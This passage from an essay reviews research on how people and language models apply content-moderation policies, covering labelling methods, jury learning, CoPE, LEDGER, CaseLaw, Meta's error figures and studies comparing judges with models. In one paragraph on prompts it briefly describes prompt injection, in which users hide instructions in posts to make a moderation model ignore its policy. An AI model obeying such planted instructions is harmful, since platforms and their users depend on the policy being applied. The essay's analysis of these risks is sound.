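People asked about features found more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically have given the same results. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The choice of question mattered especially for disputed items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the people asked about features disagreed, the two methods gave significantly different results for 63%, the highest share under any of the four codes.

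Suppose 11 of 20 people say that a comment contains obscene language, but only 9 of another 20 say that it breaks a rule against obscene language. A company that follows the majority would remove the comment if it asked the first question and leave it up if it asked the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Even when people knew the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, their answers about features implied more violations than direct judgements did. It also made no significant difference whether people judged the violation before or after the features. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when finding a violation might harm someone, whereas a mistake about a feature only describes the world wrongly. In *Study*, MIT's news report on the research, Balagopalan presents this as a hypothesis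 and says that "normative decisions are more lenient".

Likewise, models trained on answers about features wrongly classified more content as violating the rule than models trained on judgements about the rule. Training on answers about features reduced accuracy about as much as mislabelling 20% to 40% of the training examples. For the forum comments, switching to judgements about the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

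A platform that trains a classifier on people's answers to "is this toxic?" and uses it to enforce a rule against toxic posts should therefore expect it to remove more posts than people applying the rule would. The effect was fairly small for forum comments, though. A language model that reads the policy may not need such labels. But if a company asks the model which features a post has and then computes the verdict from its answers, the result might be too strict in the same way. The study did not test this.

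It is debatable which group was right. A strict believer in rules could say the lenient group was wrong, since a ban on obscene language applies even if the reviewer feels sorry for the writer. But a reviewer who is unsure whether a word is obscene has to decide how sure to be before removing a post. People asked only about the word have no reason to consider how a wrong removal would affect the post's author. The drafters could settle this by stating in the policy how much doubt is enough to leave a post up.

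### Choosing whose votes count

Voting works well when reviewers make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. If each of five reviewers is right 80% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. When people disagree about values, however, a vote can make decisions uniform without making them more correct. Suppose 60% of a large pool of reviewers would remove a post. One randomly chosen reviewer would remove it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 would remove it about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the pool would still keep it.

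Chen and Lee used their data to simulate how the makeup of a team of raters affects different users. They drew teams of 20, let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Gay, lesbian and bisexual users did as well as others only when they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when comments were decided by a majority vote of five.

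Matching the pool to the population would therefore not protect every group equally. But this measure counts only the toxicity that moderators remove, not the harmless posts they also take down. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, for example, some outsiders judged posts about Black people more severely than Black raters did. A group can be harmed both by toxic posts left up and by harmless posts taken down, so more removals would not necessarily leave it better off.

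In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose making explicit whose judgements a classifier follows. A standard classifier learns mainly from the majority's labels, which hides the views of everyone else. Their system learns to predict how each individual rater in its training data would judge a new comment, somewhat as a film service predicts which films a customer will like. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws raters who fit the description and predicts their votes. It repeats this with many juries, averages the predictions within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows who would probably dissent and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

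Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. This change in membership altered 14% of the decisions. The choice of jurors therefore affects the outcome, but the researchers had no independent way to tell whether the new decisions were better.

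The method would require a company to state whose views it was using, which gives critics something definite to challenge. It does not tell the company whom to choose, so a company that wanted a particular result could pick a jury to produce it. The jurors are also only predictions, made without the discussion or the statement from the post's author that could change a real juror's mind.

### From judgements to principles

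In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls took a different approach to persistent disagreement. He tried to show how people could derive principles for settling conflicts of interest from judgements they already make. He began by describing "competent moral judges", who need only normal intelligence but must know the relevant facts, keep an open mind, allow for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine what other people's interests mean to those people. Rawls chose these qualities because they help people learn. He deliberately avoided defining competence by a judge's race, class or opinions, whereas a jury-learning operator can choose jurors by their race or politics.

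He then counted only those of these people's judgements that met certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts carefully, and must have given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge must also feel certain, and other competent judges must generally decide similar cases the same way. If a third decided one way, a third the other way, and the rest did not know, none of their judgements would count.

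The next step is to look for principles that would give the same result in each case, whichever competent person applied them. Rawls set four tests for such principles. They should account for the judgements already collected, and competent judges should be able to accept them after free discussion. They should also help settle cases still in dispute. Finally, when a principle conflicts with one of the original judgements, people should sometimes decide on reflection that the judgement was mistaken.

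OpenAI revises a guideline until GPT‑4's labels match those of the company's experts, which resembles the search for such principles. But the same experts write the guideline, and OpenAI does not test whether people outside the company would accept the result. Frontline moderators would not qualify as Rawls's judges either, because they decide in seconds and do not hear from the person who posted the content.

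Most judgements about contested posts would fail Rawls's test of stability, so he would have to start with clearer cases and hope that the principles he found there would settle the rest. In his own example, about freedom of thought and speech, the Inquisition justified persecuting heretics by saying that they endangered other people's salvation. Rawls answered that one interest should give way to another only when there is good evidence that they would seriously conflict. This principle would rule out removing a post for purely speculative harm. But two people could accept it and still disagree about whether the pain a reclaimed slur causes some readers is serious enough to justify removing the post. Rawls claimed only that a reasonable procedure might settle some conflicts.

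One of his conditions is that the judgements must not come from consciously applying the principles being tested, because they would then agree with those principles automatically. This limits what agreement among moderators can prove. The kappa of 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' second group showed that the guidelines were clear and that people had followed them. It was not evidence that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly, since a clear but badly chosen definition could have produced the same figure.

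Agreement among reviewers also doesn't prove that they have understood the policy. The moderators in India who mistakenly removed pictures of people kissing may well have agreed with one another. A company can discover that kind of mistake by comparing a sample of reviewers' decisions with those of the people who wrote the policy. To find out whether the policy itself is right, it would need the judgements of people who have not been trained to apply it, and those people disagree about contested posts.

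## Do language models apply a written policy faithfully and consistently?

A company that replaces its reviewers with one language model no longer has to get thousands of people to interpret its policy the same way, but it does have to know how the model applies it. The model's decisions are repeatable if it gives the same answer every time it receives the same post and policy. They are faithful if they follow from the text of the policy. They are correct if the platform should treat the post that way, which depends partly on whether the policy is good. A filter that removes every post containing a listed slur is perfectly repeatable and faithful to its list, but it would have removed the Arabic post.

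Defenders of uniform rules promise decisions that are repeatable and faithful to the policy, and leave correctness to the people who write it. No rule determines its own application, as Wittgenstein's example of a pupil continuing a number series shows, so fidelity can only mean reading the words as their drafters would. Fidelity is harder to measure than repeatability, which anyone can check by asking a model the same question twice.

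### Training on policies that contradict each other

A language model learns what hate speech usually looks like during training, before anyone gives it a policy. When a company asks it to apply one, it may classify posts by what it learned in training instead. Both methods give the same answer for most posts, so a high accuracy score does not show whether the model used the policy.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove this shortcut. Its model, the Content Policy Evaluator, takes a policy and a post and outputs a one-digit verdict. The model is about a hundredth the size of the leading models its makers had in mind, so a platform can run it cheaply on every post.

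Each training example combined a policy, a post and the right label for that post under that policy. The same post also appeared with other policies and other labels. For example, a broad hate speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one forbids only violent threats against a few. A subtle slight violates the broad policy but complies with the narrow one. A model that applies one general definition of hate speech will give the same answer both times, so one answer must be wrong. The training did not depend on whether the policies were wise.

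The method works only if each policy gives a clear answer, because a vague one would let the model rely on its general impressions. To find unclear passages, the team wrote a policy, had Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus change the wording as much as possible without changing the meaning, and tidied up the result. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, the team chose the one that better fitted the original policy. They used these cases to rewrite the policy, and repeated the process until the labels from the two wordings matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

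They made four more versions of each finished policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made versions that differed only in a detail, such as whether a particular group was on the protected list.

Comparing a tool's labels under two wordings of a policy is a good way to find ambiguity. If a rewording that should preserve the meaning changes a decision, either the text is unclear or the tool is unstable, and a drafter would want to know about both. But Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers, while their procedure compares one AI tool's answers under the two wordings. If the tool, SafetyKit, misread both versions in the same way, the labels would match and nobody would review them.

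### CoPE's results, and what its policies leave out

The team tested CoPE on posts and policy versions kept out of its training. On hate speech, it achieved an F1 score of 91%, against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. CoPE found 93% of the violations, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. However, 11% of the posts CoPE flagged did not violate the policy, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. A platform that cares more about wrongful removals than missed violations might therefore prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower F1 score.

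CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% on Ethos, an outside collection of posts labeled by other people. CoPE's lead on the team's own posts may partly come from having learned how SafetyKit and the team label posts. Matching a far larger model on unfamiliar data is still a strong result, although GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026.

CoPE scored lowest on harassment, at 73%. It found 78% of the violations, and 31% of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o scored much worse, at 30%, because it found only 17% of the violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not know whether their data were inconsistent or harassment is harder to judge. The second explanation is plausible because the model is given only the message, and an unwelcome fifth message can look the same as a friendly first one.

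These overall scores also measure fidelity to the policy only indirectly. Many posts get the same label under every policy, so a model could label them correctly without using the policy. A more direct test would count how often CoPE's label changes when someone changes only the relevant clause.

The most important limit is that the policies cover only what a reader can find in the post. To make them clear enough, the team left out anything that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended. Decisions about many contested posts depend on those questions. A platform may need to know whether a rumour about a polling station is true before deciding whether to remove it, and Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs depends on how the speaker intends the word.

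Drafters can sometimes write a rule about a visible sign of intention instead of the intention itself. A policy could allow any post that explains a slur and says that people have used it against the author. That would protect the Arabic post, whose caption did both, but not an affectionate "cholo" between friends who see no need to explain themselves. So CoPE is good evidence that even a small model can follow a policy that leaves little to judgement, at least in English, the only language the team tested, but it doesn't show that a model can reliably decide whether somebody is using a slur "in an empowering way".

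CoPE also doesn't output reasons for its decisions. Willner had listed the ability to produce them among the main advantages of language models over older classifiers, and the team hopes to add this later.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Gomez and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier 40 times from different random starting points and kept the 35 versions that were about equally accurate. On 34% of the statements, at least two of these versions disagreed. The figure was 24% for another classifier, of which they kept 18 versions.

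Those percentages include every statement on which at least one version disagreed with the rest, so they overstate how much a single retraining would change. Any two versions disagreed on only about 8% of statements for one classifier and 7% for the other. Some of these disagreements were over statements on which the human raters had been unanimous, so disputes among people don't explain all of them.

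Each finished classifier would still give the same post the same score every time, so the experiment does not show that a classifier's scores are unrepeatable. It also does not test whether classifiers apply a written policy faithfully, because these were never given one.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models as content moderators. In September the researchers published 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two of them labelled every post by Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two's agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 (kappa). Bluesky does not publish its instructions to human moderators, so the researchers supplemented its policy with the rules of Hive, a company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels.

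On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing system. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts but found only 12% of the violations. Gemini found 67% of them, though 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Fewer than 30 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy, so a few different decisions would have changed these scores noticeably.

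The researchers also varied how much of the policy the models received. The models flagged far too many posts when given only a short definition of each label. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%, so the models were using the text. Yet between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same regardless of how much of the policy it received.

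Majumdar and colleagues present that figure as a sign of stability. It may also mean that most posts are so plainly acceptable or unacceptable that the details of a policy don't affect the decision. If so, the contested posts are mostly among the remaining 4% or 5%, where the policy's wording does affect it.

Some models barely respond to a new policy. Meta trained Llama Guard to enforce a fixed list of safety categories. On the random posts, it scored 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same Bluesky policy. Training on a single set of rules seems to have made Llama Guard worse at following any other, a problem that CoPE's contradictory policies are meant to prevent.

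### Which model read the policy correctly?

Majumdar and colleagues asked two models with public weights, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions about posts Bluesky had already moderated. When the models chose the same label, they cited much the same rules. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58.

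When the models disagreed, Gemma often labelled a post rude that Qwen classed as harmless. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. They also disagreed about an obscene insult to both Christ and the reader, which Gemma labelled intolerance because it attacked Christian feeling and Qwen labelled rude because of its language.

Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, with the option of choosing both or neither. Their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). In disputes over whether a post was rude or harmless, they agreed only 40% of the time.

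Both annotators belonged to the team that had labelled the full set of posts with good agreement. If they cannot agree on which model's reading of a passage is correct, it makes little sense to call either model unfaithful. The text permits both readings, so a company that installs Gemma instead of Qwen chooses one of them for all its users, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

This is less troubling than the accidents that Gomez and colleagues found, because the drafters can address it. Once they see that one model prioritizes the definition of rudeness and another prioritizes the exceptions, they can state in the policy which should prevail. But the models' citations may not show how they decided. The experiment also doesn't establish that a model would give the same answer to the same case each time in ordinary use, because the researchers used a setting that removes most of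 the randomness from a model's answers.

### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues describe language models as applying "rules by the millions", tiny rules that are each adapted to a particular combination of words and circumstances. Nobody wrote these rules or could read them all. A platform may therefore publish a text made of rules but enforce it as if it were a standard, leaving even users who have studied the text unable to predict what will happen to their posts. Lawyers make a similar distinction between the law on the books and the law in action.

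This description fits a trained classifier well, because the published policy affects the classifier only through the people who labelled its training posts. It less obviously fits a model that is given the text of the policy.

To show that a model applies rules of its own, Keydar and colleagues use a simplified prompt from online tutorials for finding content that promotes violence, illegal activities or hate speech. The prompt never defines hate speech, so any reader, human or machine, would have to supply a definition. The example therefore shows the effect of a vague instruction, and is weak evidence about a model given several thousand words of definitions and exceptions. The experiments with CoPE and with Bluesky's policy are better evidence. In both, changing the policy's text changed the decisions, so the models were not simply applying rules of their own.

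Keydar and colleagues think a company could train a model to follow its rules more literally, but that heavy training of this kind would destroy the sensitivity to context for which companies wanted language models. CoPE's makers avoided some of this difficulty by choosing policies that needed little context, but a company that wants to protect reclaimed slurs can't do that.

A narrower version of the claim therefore holds. Where a policy leaves something open, the model must fill the gap with patterns it learned elsewhere, which are too numerous for anyone to list. This may happen rarely with a ban on posting home addresses, but it happens in nearly every case with a word like "empowering". The model may still fill the gap the same way each time, but a user who has only the policy cannot know how.

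Human moderators also fill gaps in ways that users cannot foresee, as the reviewers in India did. But before a company uses a model on real posts, it can test the model on thousands of invented ones to find out how it applies a word.

### What a prompt cannot guarantee

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (July 2026), Neumann, Turk and colleagues doubt that a written instruction can control a model at all. The paper is an argument and reports no new experiments.

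A moderation policy is rarely the only instruction a model receives. Developers of general-purpose models also give them instructions, and train them to prioritize these over anything a customer writes. A platform that uses such a model adds its policy to these instructions, some of which it may be unable to see. For instance, a developer's instruction to avoid repeating slurs might affect how the model handles a post about them. People can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in their posts to try to make the model ignore the policy.

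Hidden instructions from a developer are most worrying for companies that rent someone else's model. Meta develops its own, and anyone can download CoPE and run it. Prompt injection threatens all these models to some degree, and one successful trick could work on every post, whereas a person who fools one moderator still has to fool the next. Neumann and colleagues say prompts cannot provide "governance guarantees", but that is a very demanding standard. Nobody can guarantee that contractors will follow a policy either, so it is more useful to ask how often each method fails.

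They also worry about how automation would affect the policy itself. Moderators who argue over difficult posts often discover what their rules ought to mean, and members of volunteer communities learn a lot about their own norms by enforcing them. If a model takes over this work, people lose that chance to learn. They may also rewrite the rules to suit the model, until a community's guidelines contain only what the model can apply.

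CoPE's method shows how a model could become more faithful to a policy while the policy gets worse. The team revised each policy until an AI tool gave the same labels under two wordings. Removing an ambiguity improves a policy, but a drafter under pressure to reach 0.9 could instead delete an exception that the tool keeps applying unevenly.

### Checking the exceptions first

Two methods published in November 2026 are meant to make models more reliable without retraining them whenever the policy changes. Badhe and Tiwari's *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) starts from a common problem, which is that a rule added to prevent one mistake causes others on posts that the model used to judge correctly. For example, a rule written to catch disguised insults may also catch people who quote those insults to condemn them.

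The LEDGER system leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a "playbook" of 10 or 11 short clauses. Within each section of the policy, the model that judges posts must check the exceptions before it looks for violations, and each clause includes the conditions under which it does not apply. A second model drafts the clauses from a few hundred labelled examples. The judging model cites the clause it used, so the system can count how many mistakes each clause corrected and how many it introduced, then keep, revise or delete the clause accordingly.

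The effect on accuracy is simple arithmetic:

change in accuracy = (mistakes corrected − mistakes introduced) / number of posts

On 500 posts from the HateXplain collection, the playbook corrected 79 mistakes and introduced 37, raising accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%. The F1 score, averaged over the three categories (hateful, offensive and normal), rose from 58.9% to 68.4%.

The playbook also reduced how often the model wrongly labeled harmless or merely offensive posts about protected groups as hate speech, from 40.9% to 16.8%. On a different collection, where the model had mainly been missing subtle prejudice, wrongful labels rose from 7.4% to 18.5%, or from two posts to five out of 27. That is too few posts to conclude much, but it shows that a playbook designed to catch more violations may not reduce false accusations.

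One clause requires the model to treat reclaimed slurs as normal speech when members of a group use them in a friendly way, about themselves or to condemn bigotry, unless the post expresses hostility to the group. The model cited this clause for 54 of the training posts and was right about 39 of them. Compared with using the policy alone, it corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 10. Checking the exception first ensures that the model considers it, which at least one reviewer of the Arabic post may not have done, but the model still has to determine whether a remark is friendly.

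It is also unclear whether the playbook makes the model apply the official policy more faithfully. Badhe and Tiwari measured success by agreement with the people who had labelled the posts. If those people departed from the official definitions, the model would have learned from the playbook to do the same. The playbook amounts to a second policy, more detailed than the official one and with more influence over difficult cases. Badhe and Tiwari want experts and the people affected to review it before anyone uses it. Unless the company also publishes it, the policy users read will omit the rules that decide their cases, much as Willner said of most published standards.

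### Deciding by precedent

The other method doesn't use the policy text when it decides on a post. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this method, CaseLaw, at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and describe it in *Case as Judge*. A specialised model first writes a structured summary of each post, quoting its most telling phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions, discards any that aren't similar enough, and gives the new post the most common label among the rest. If none is similar enough, the new post goes to a person.

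When the policy changes, the company relabels the affected precedents without changing the software. To test this, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. They used most of the posts to build the system and kept 5,000 for the test. CaseLaw's precision (the share of its labels that were right) averaged 84.6% over the four levels under the old policy and 82.9% under the new one. The precision of a language model trained on labelled examples fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

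The comparison somewhat favors CaseLaw because experts relabeled its precedents, while at least one competing method kept its old labels. Relabeling is also the most demanding part of the method, since someone has to decide what the new policy means for each kind of case before the system can follow it.

Lu and colleagues also tested repeatability by processing 5,000 posts five times. When their specialised model wrote the summaries, the five closest precedents were the same every time. When general-purpose language models wrote them, the closest precedents changed for between 7.6% and 22.6% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. The decisions varied less, because a change of precedents doesn't always change the result. But a company should not assume that a leading language model will treat the same post identically twice.

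The test repeated identical posts, so it does not show what happens when two people say the same thing in different words. Perfect repeatability also does not help if the library contains the wrong precedents. If the library holds many insults that use a certain slur but no examples of the targeted group reclaiming it, a reclaimed use would resemble the insults more than anything else, and the system would remove it every time.

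Majumdar and colleagues found a similar result on Bluesky. When they gave models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, the models flagged too many posts. The models did better with typical examples of each violation, and the best one then scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. CaseLaw's library includes safe posts as well as violations, which should reduce over-flagging if it has the right safe posts.

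A system of precedents has an advantage on contested posts because it compares cases, which Burton thought anyone applying a vague rule must do. It could also show a user the earlier decisions that counted against her, and she could explain why her post was different. But using precedents differs from applying one written policy to everyone, because the people who label the precedents interpret the policy and the system extends their interpretations to new posts. Whether the results are faithful to the text depends on those interpretations.

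### Meta's figures and its employees' complaints

Meta said in November 2026 that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. A company can always find more violations by removing more posts, but it would normally also remove more permitted posts. So if Meta counted wrongful removals as mistakes, the two figures together imply that its systems are better than its reviewers at telling violations from permitted posts, on whatever mix of posts it tested.

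The mix of routine and contested posts matters a great deal, because total mistakes can fall while mistakes on contested posts rise. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 85 on routine posts and 15 on contested ones. A model that makes 62 mistakes on the routine posts and 25 on the contested ones makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but two-thirds more on the contested posts. Meta's figure is equally compatible with this result and with an improvement on both kinds of post.

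The figure also depends on who decides what a mistake is. If Meta compared each decision with the judgement of the people who write its policy, it measured roughly how faithfully the systems apply that policy. If it used the majority view of ordinary reviewers, it measured how well the systems predict those reviewers. The Decoder reports that the models had learned from these reviewers' past decisions. Neither comparison would show that the decisions were correct, because that depends partly on whether the policy is right. An average error rate also doesn't show whether a system would make the same decision each time, since it can make fewer mistakes overall and still make different ones on each run.

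Meta employees gave the Guardian a less favourable account, describing systems that miss nuance and perform poorly in languages other than English. People who see wrongful removals every day can identify kinds of failure that an average hides, and the research would lead us to expect these kinds. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English, and Badhe and Tiwari used only English posts.

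But employees notice failures more readily than the millions of decisions that go well, and some may fear for their own jobs or their colleagues'. We can't tell from their account how common the failures are, or whether human reviewers made fewer. People also disagree about how to judge posts, as five fluent Arabic speakers did about the Arabic post.

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate. Meta could do much to settle the matter by publishing its error rates for each language, with separate figures for posts its auditors disagree on.

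## When following the rule gives an unjust result

A model that followed its policy perfectly would still reach some results that the people who wrote the policy regret. Aristotle expected this of every general law. It happened at Facebook long before language models, because the company trained its reviewers to apply detailed rules with as little discretion as possible. In two cases from that period, reviewers followed their training, and many people thought the results were wrong.

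### A photograph that reviewers learned to remove

In 1972 Nick Ut, a photographer for the Associated Press, took a picture of a naked nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Tom Egeland, a Norwegian author, posted it on Facebook in August 2016 with other photographs that he said had changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it and banned him from posting for 24 hours. Other Norwegians posted it in protest, and Facebook also removed it from the pages of the newspaper Aftenposten and the prime minister, Erna Solberg. In an open letter quoted in KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*, Aftenposten's editor, Espen Egil Hansen, accused Mark Zuckerberg of making rules that did not distinguish between child pornography and famous war photographs, and of enforcing them "without allowing space for good judgement". Facebook first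 replied that it could hardly allow one picture of a naked child and forbid others, but it restored the photograph the next day.

WAMC (2016) reported that one person had flagged the photograph and another had deleted it, although Hansen had also complained about algorithms. The reviewers had read the rule correctly. Two former employees told Reuters that trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, because it showed a naked child, in distress, who had not consented to the picture (Toh, 2016, *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies*). Kate Klonick thought Facebook had probably deleted it thousands of times. A language model with the same instructions would have deleted it every time.

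The fault was therefore that the rule lacked an exception and nobody on the front line had the authority to make one. Reviewers had applied the rule correctly, and it was reasonable for most pictures of naked children. The Associated Press had faced the same problem in 1972. Techdirt (2020) recounts that the agency had its own policy against nudity and at first resisted the photograph, but its editors had the authority to set the policy aside and did so. Ut won a Pulitzer Prize the following year.

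Facebook could easily exempt Ut's picture, because software can recognise copies of it. A general exception is harder to write. An exception for nudity in photographs of recognised historical importance would not have covered the picture on the day he took it, when it had no history or prize and somebody had to see its importance without them.

Facebook chose to leave such cases to judgement. In October 2016, Kaplan and Osofsky announced in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* that the company would start allowing more newsworthy posts that broke its rules, though they called newsworthiness "highly subjective". Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* says that specialists now weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, considering factors such as whether the country is at war or has a free press. They recorded only 44 of these decisions between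 June 2024 and June 2025, six of which applied to something broader than a single post, such as a phrase.

The allowance is applied so rarely that it can correct only a tiny fraction of the mistakes that a general policy causes, and it can be slow. In the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), Meta took 18 months to decide on a video, which by then had 21.8 million views. The Board noted that only Meta's expert teams could apply the allowance. In an earlier case about graphic content, the Oversight Board (2022) concluded that the allowance does not work at scale and advised Meta to add to the rule itself an exception for documenting abuses.

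Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy makes a written exception for nude images shared in the context of famine, genocide or war crimes. The exception covers only adults, so the photograph of Kim Phuc, who was a child when it was taken, remains on Facebook under the newsworthiness allowance instead.

### White men and black children

In the other case, the rule itself was at fault. In *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) described a slide from Facebook's training material. It asked reviewers whether the policy protected female drivers, black children or white men, and the correct answer was white men.

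Facebook protected groups defined by traits such as race, sex and religion. If a description added a trait that was not on the list, the group became a "subset" and lost most of its protection. "White men" were therefore protected, since race and sex were both listed, but "black children" lost most of their protection because age was not. Under the same rule, Facebook left up a post in which a US congressman, Clay Higgins, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. It removed a post by the poet Didi Delgado that called all white people racist, and disabled her account for seven days.

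The drafters wrote the rule this way because they thought that groups such as female drivers did not need special protection, and they preferred to allow speech when in doubt. But an attack on black children can still be an attack on their race, and mentioning their age does not make it less harmful. The drafters had apparently not considered such groups when they generalised from examples like female drivers.

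A company can correct this kind of fault by editing the text. Facebook added age to its list after ProPublica's story appeared, and Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy now protects age when a post mentions it together with another protected trait. This is an advantage of written rules, because one edit changes every later decision if reviewers follow the text. But the rule was secret until ProPublica obtained the documents, so outsiders could not have criticised it earlier.

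Facebook's decision to protect every race and sex equally is harder to call a mistake. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that such colour-blindness would "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, who ran policy at Facebook, replied that a global company could not expect perfect outcomes when people's ideas of acceptable speech differ so much. In material for a policy forum, Facebook (2019) reported that people found "boys are gross" less severe than "the trans community is gross", although its rules prohibited both. People will consider this equal treatment unjust if they think a hate speech policy exists to protect vulnerable groups, but not if they think it should hold everyone to the same standard of behaviour. Adding an exception to the rule cannot settle that dispute, because it is about the rule's purpose.

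Reviewers also made mistakes in applying the rules. ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* reports that when Facebook was asked about 49 decisions that readers had complained about, it admitted that its reviewers had been wrong in 22 cases and defended them in 19. Readers had picked out decisions they disliked, so these figures do not give an error rate. A model that followed the rules perfectly would have avoided the 22 mistakes but still made the 19 decisions that Facebook defended.

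The power to override a rule can also produce injustice. In December 2015, Donald Trump, then running for president, posted a call to stop Muslims from entering the United States. It appeared to break Facebook's rule against calls to exclude a religious group, but Zuckerberg let it stay because it was part of the political debate. Klonick told ProPublica she feared that famous and powerful people were the ones who could get rules changed. The napalm photograph supports her concern, since Facebook reconsidered only after a national newspaper and a prime minister objected. In Meta's latest figures, 20 of the 44 newsworthiness decisions concerned posts by politicians.

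### Judges and models decide the same cases

Courts also face cases in which sympathy conflicts with the written law, and researchers have given some of these to both judges and language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. To measure the effects of sympathy and precedent separately, the researchers used four versions of the case, in which the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or conflicted with it.

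OpenAI's GPT-4o decided almost purely by the law, responding to the precedent and not to the defendant's character. Sympathy influenced the 31 US federal judges in the original experiment, and precedent mattered much less to them. Law students who took part decided more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by telling it to take sympathy into account and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither instruction worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The size of sympathy's effect on judges is uncertain, because with 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges would have decided each version.

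In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges. Lawtee describes the case in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*: a driver gives a friend a lift and has an accident that injures the friend. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota uses a standard that requires the judge to determine which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also varied how sympathetic the parties were.

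GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges reportedly did so about half the time. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference may have been due to chance. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

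With only two states to choose from, judges would also have been right about half the time if they had tossed a coin. They would have got a similar score by always choosing the law that helped the more sympathetic party, if that law was correct in half of the versions. The overall score therefore does not show whether the judges were careless or were pursuing a result they thought fair. Some were certainly careless. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner said that judges had made occasional mistakes of fact or law, while the models made none.

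*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined the conflict between law and justice in six experiments with short invented cases. It collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules.

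People changed their decisions when they had to give reasons or when they saw precedents, but neither had much effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

This rigidity seems to arise because the models treat an instruction to follow the law as an instruction to ignore everything else. Ignorance of what people think is fair is probably not the cause, since Arbel found that models reproduce many ordinary judgements about blame and consent. A platform that tells a model to apply its policy should expect something similar. The decisions would be uniform, as the platform wanted, but the model would also consistently remove the next photograph like Ut's.

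### Correction or mistake?

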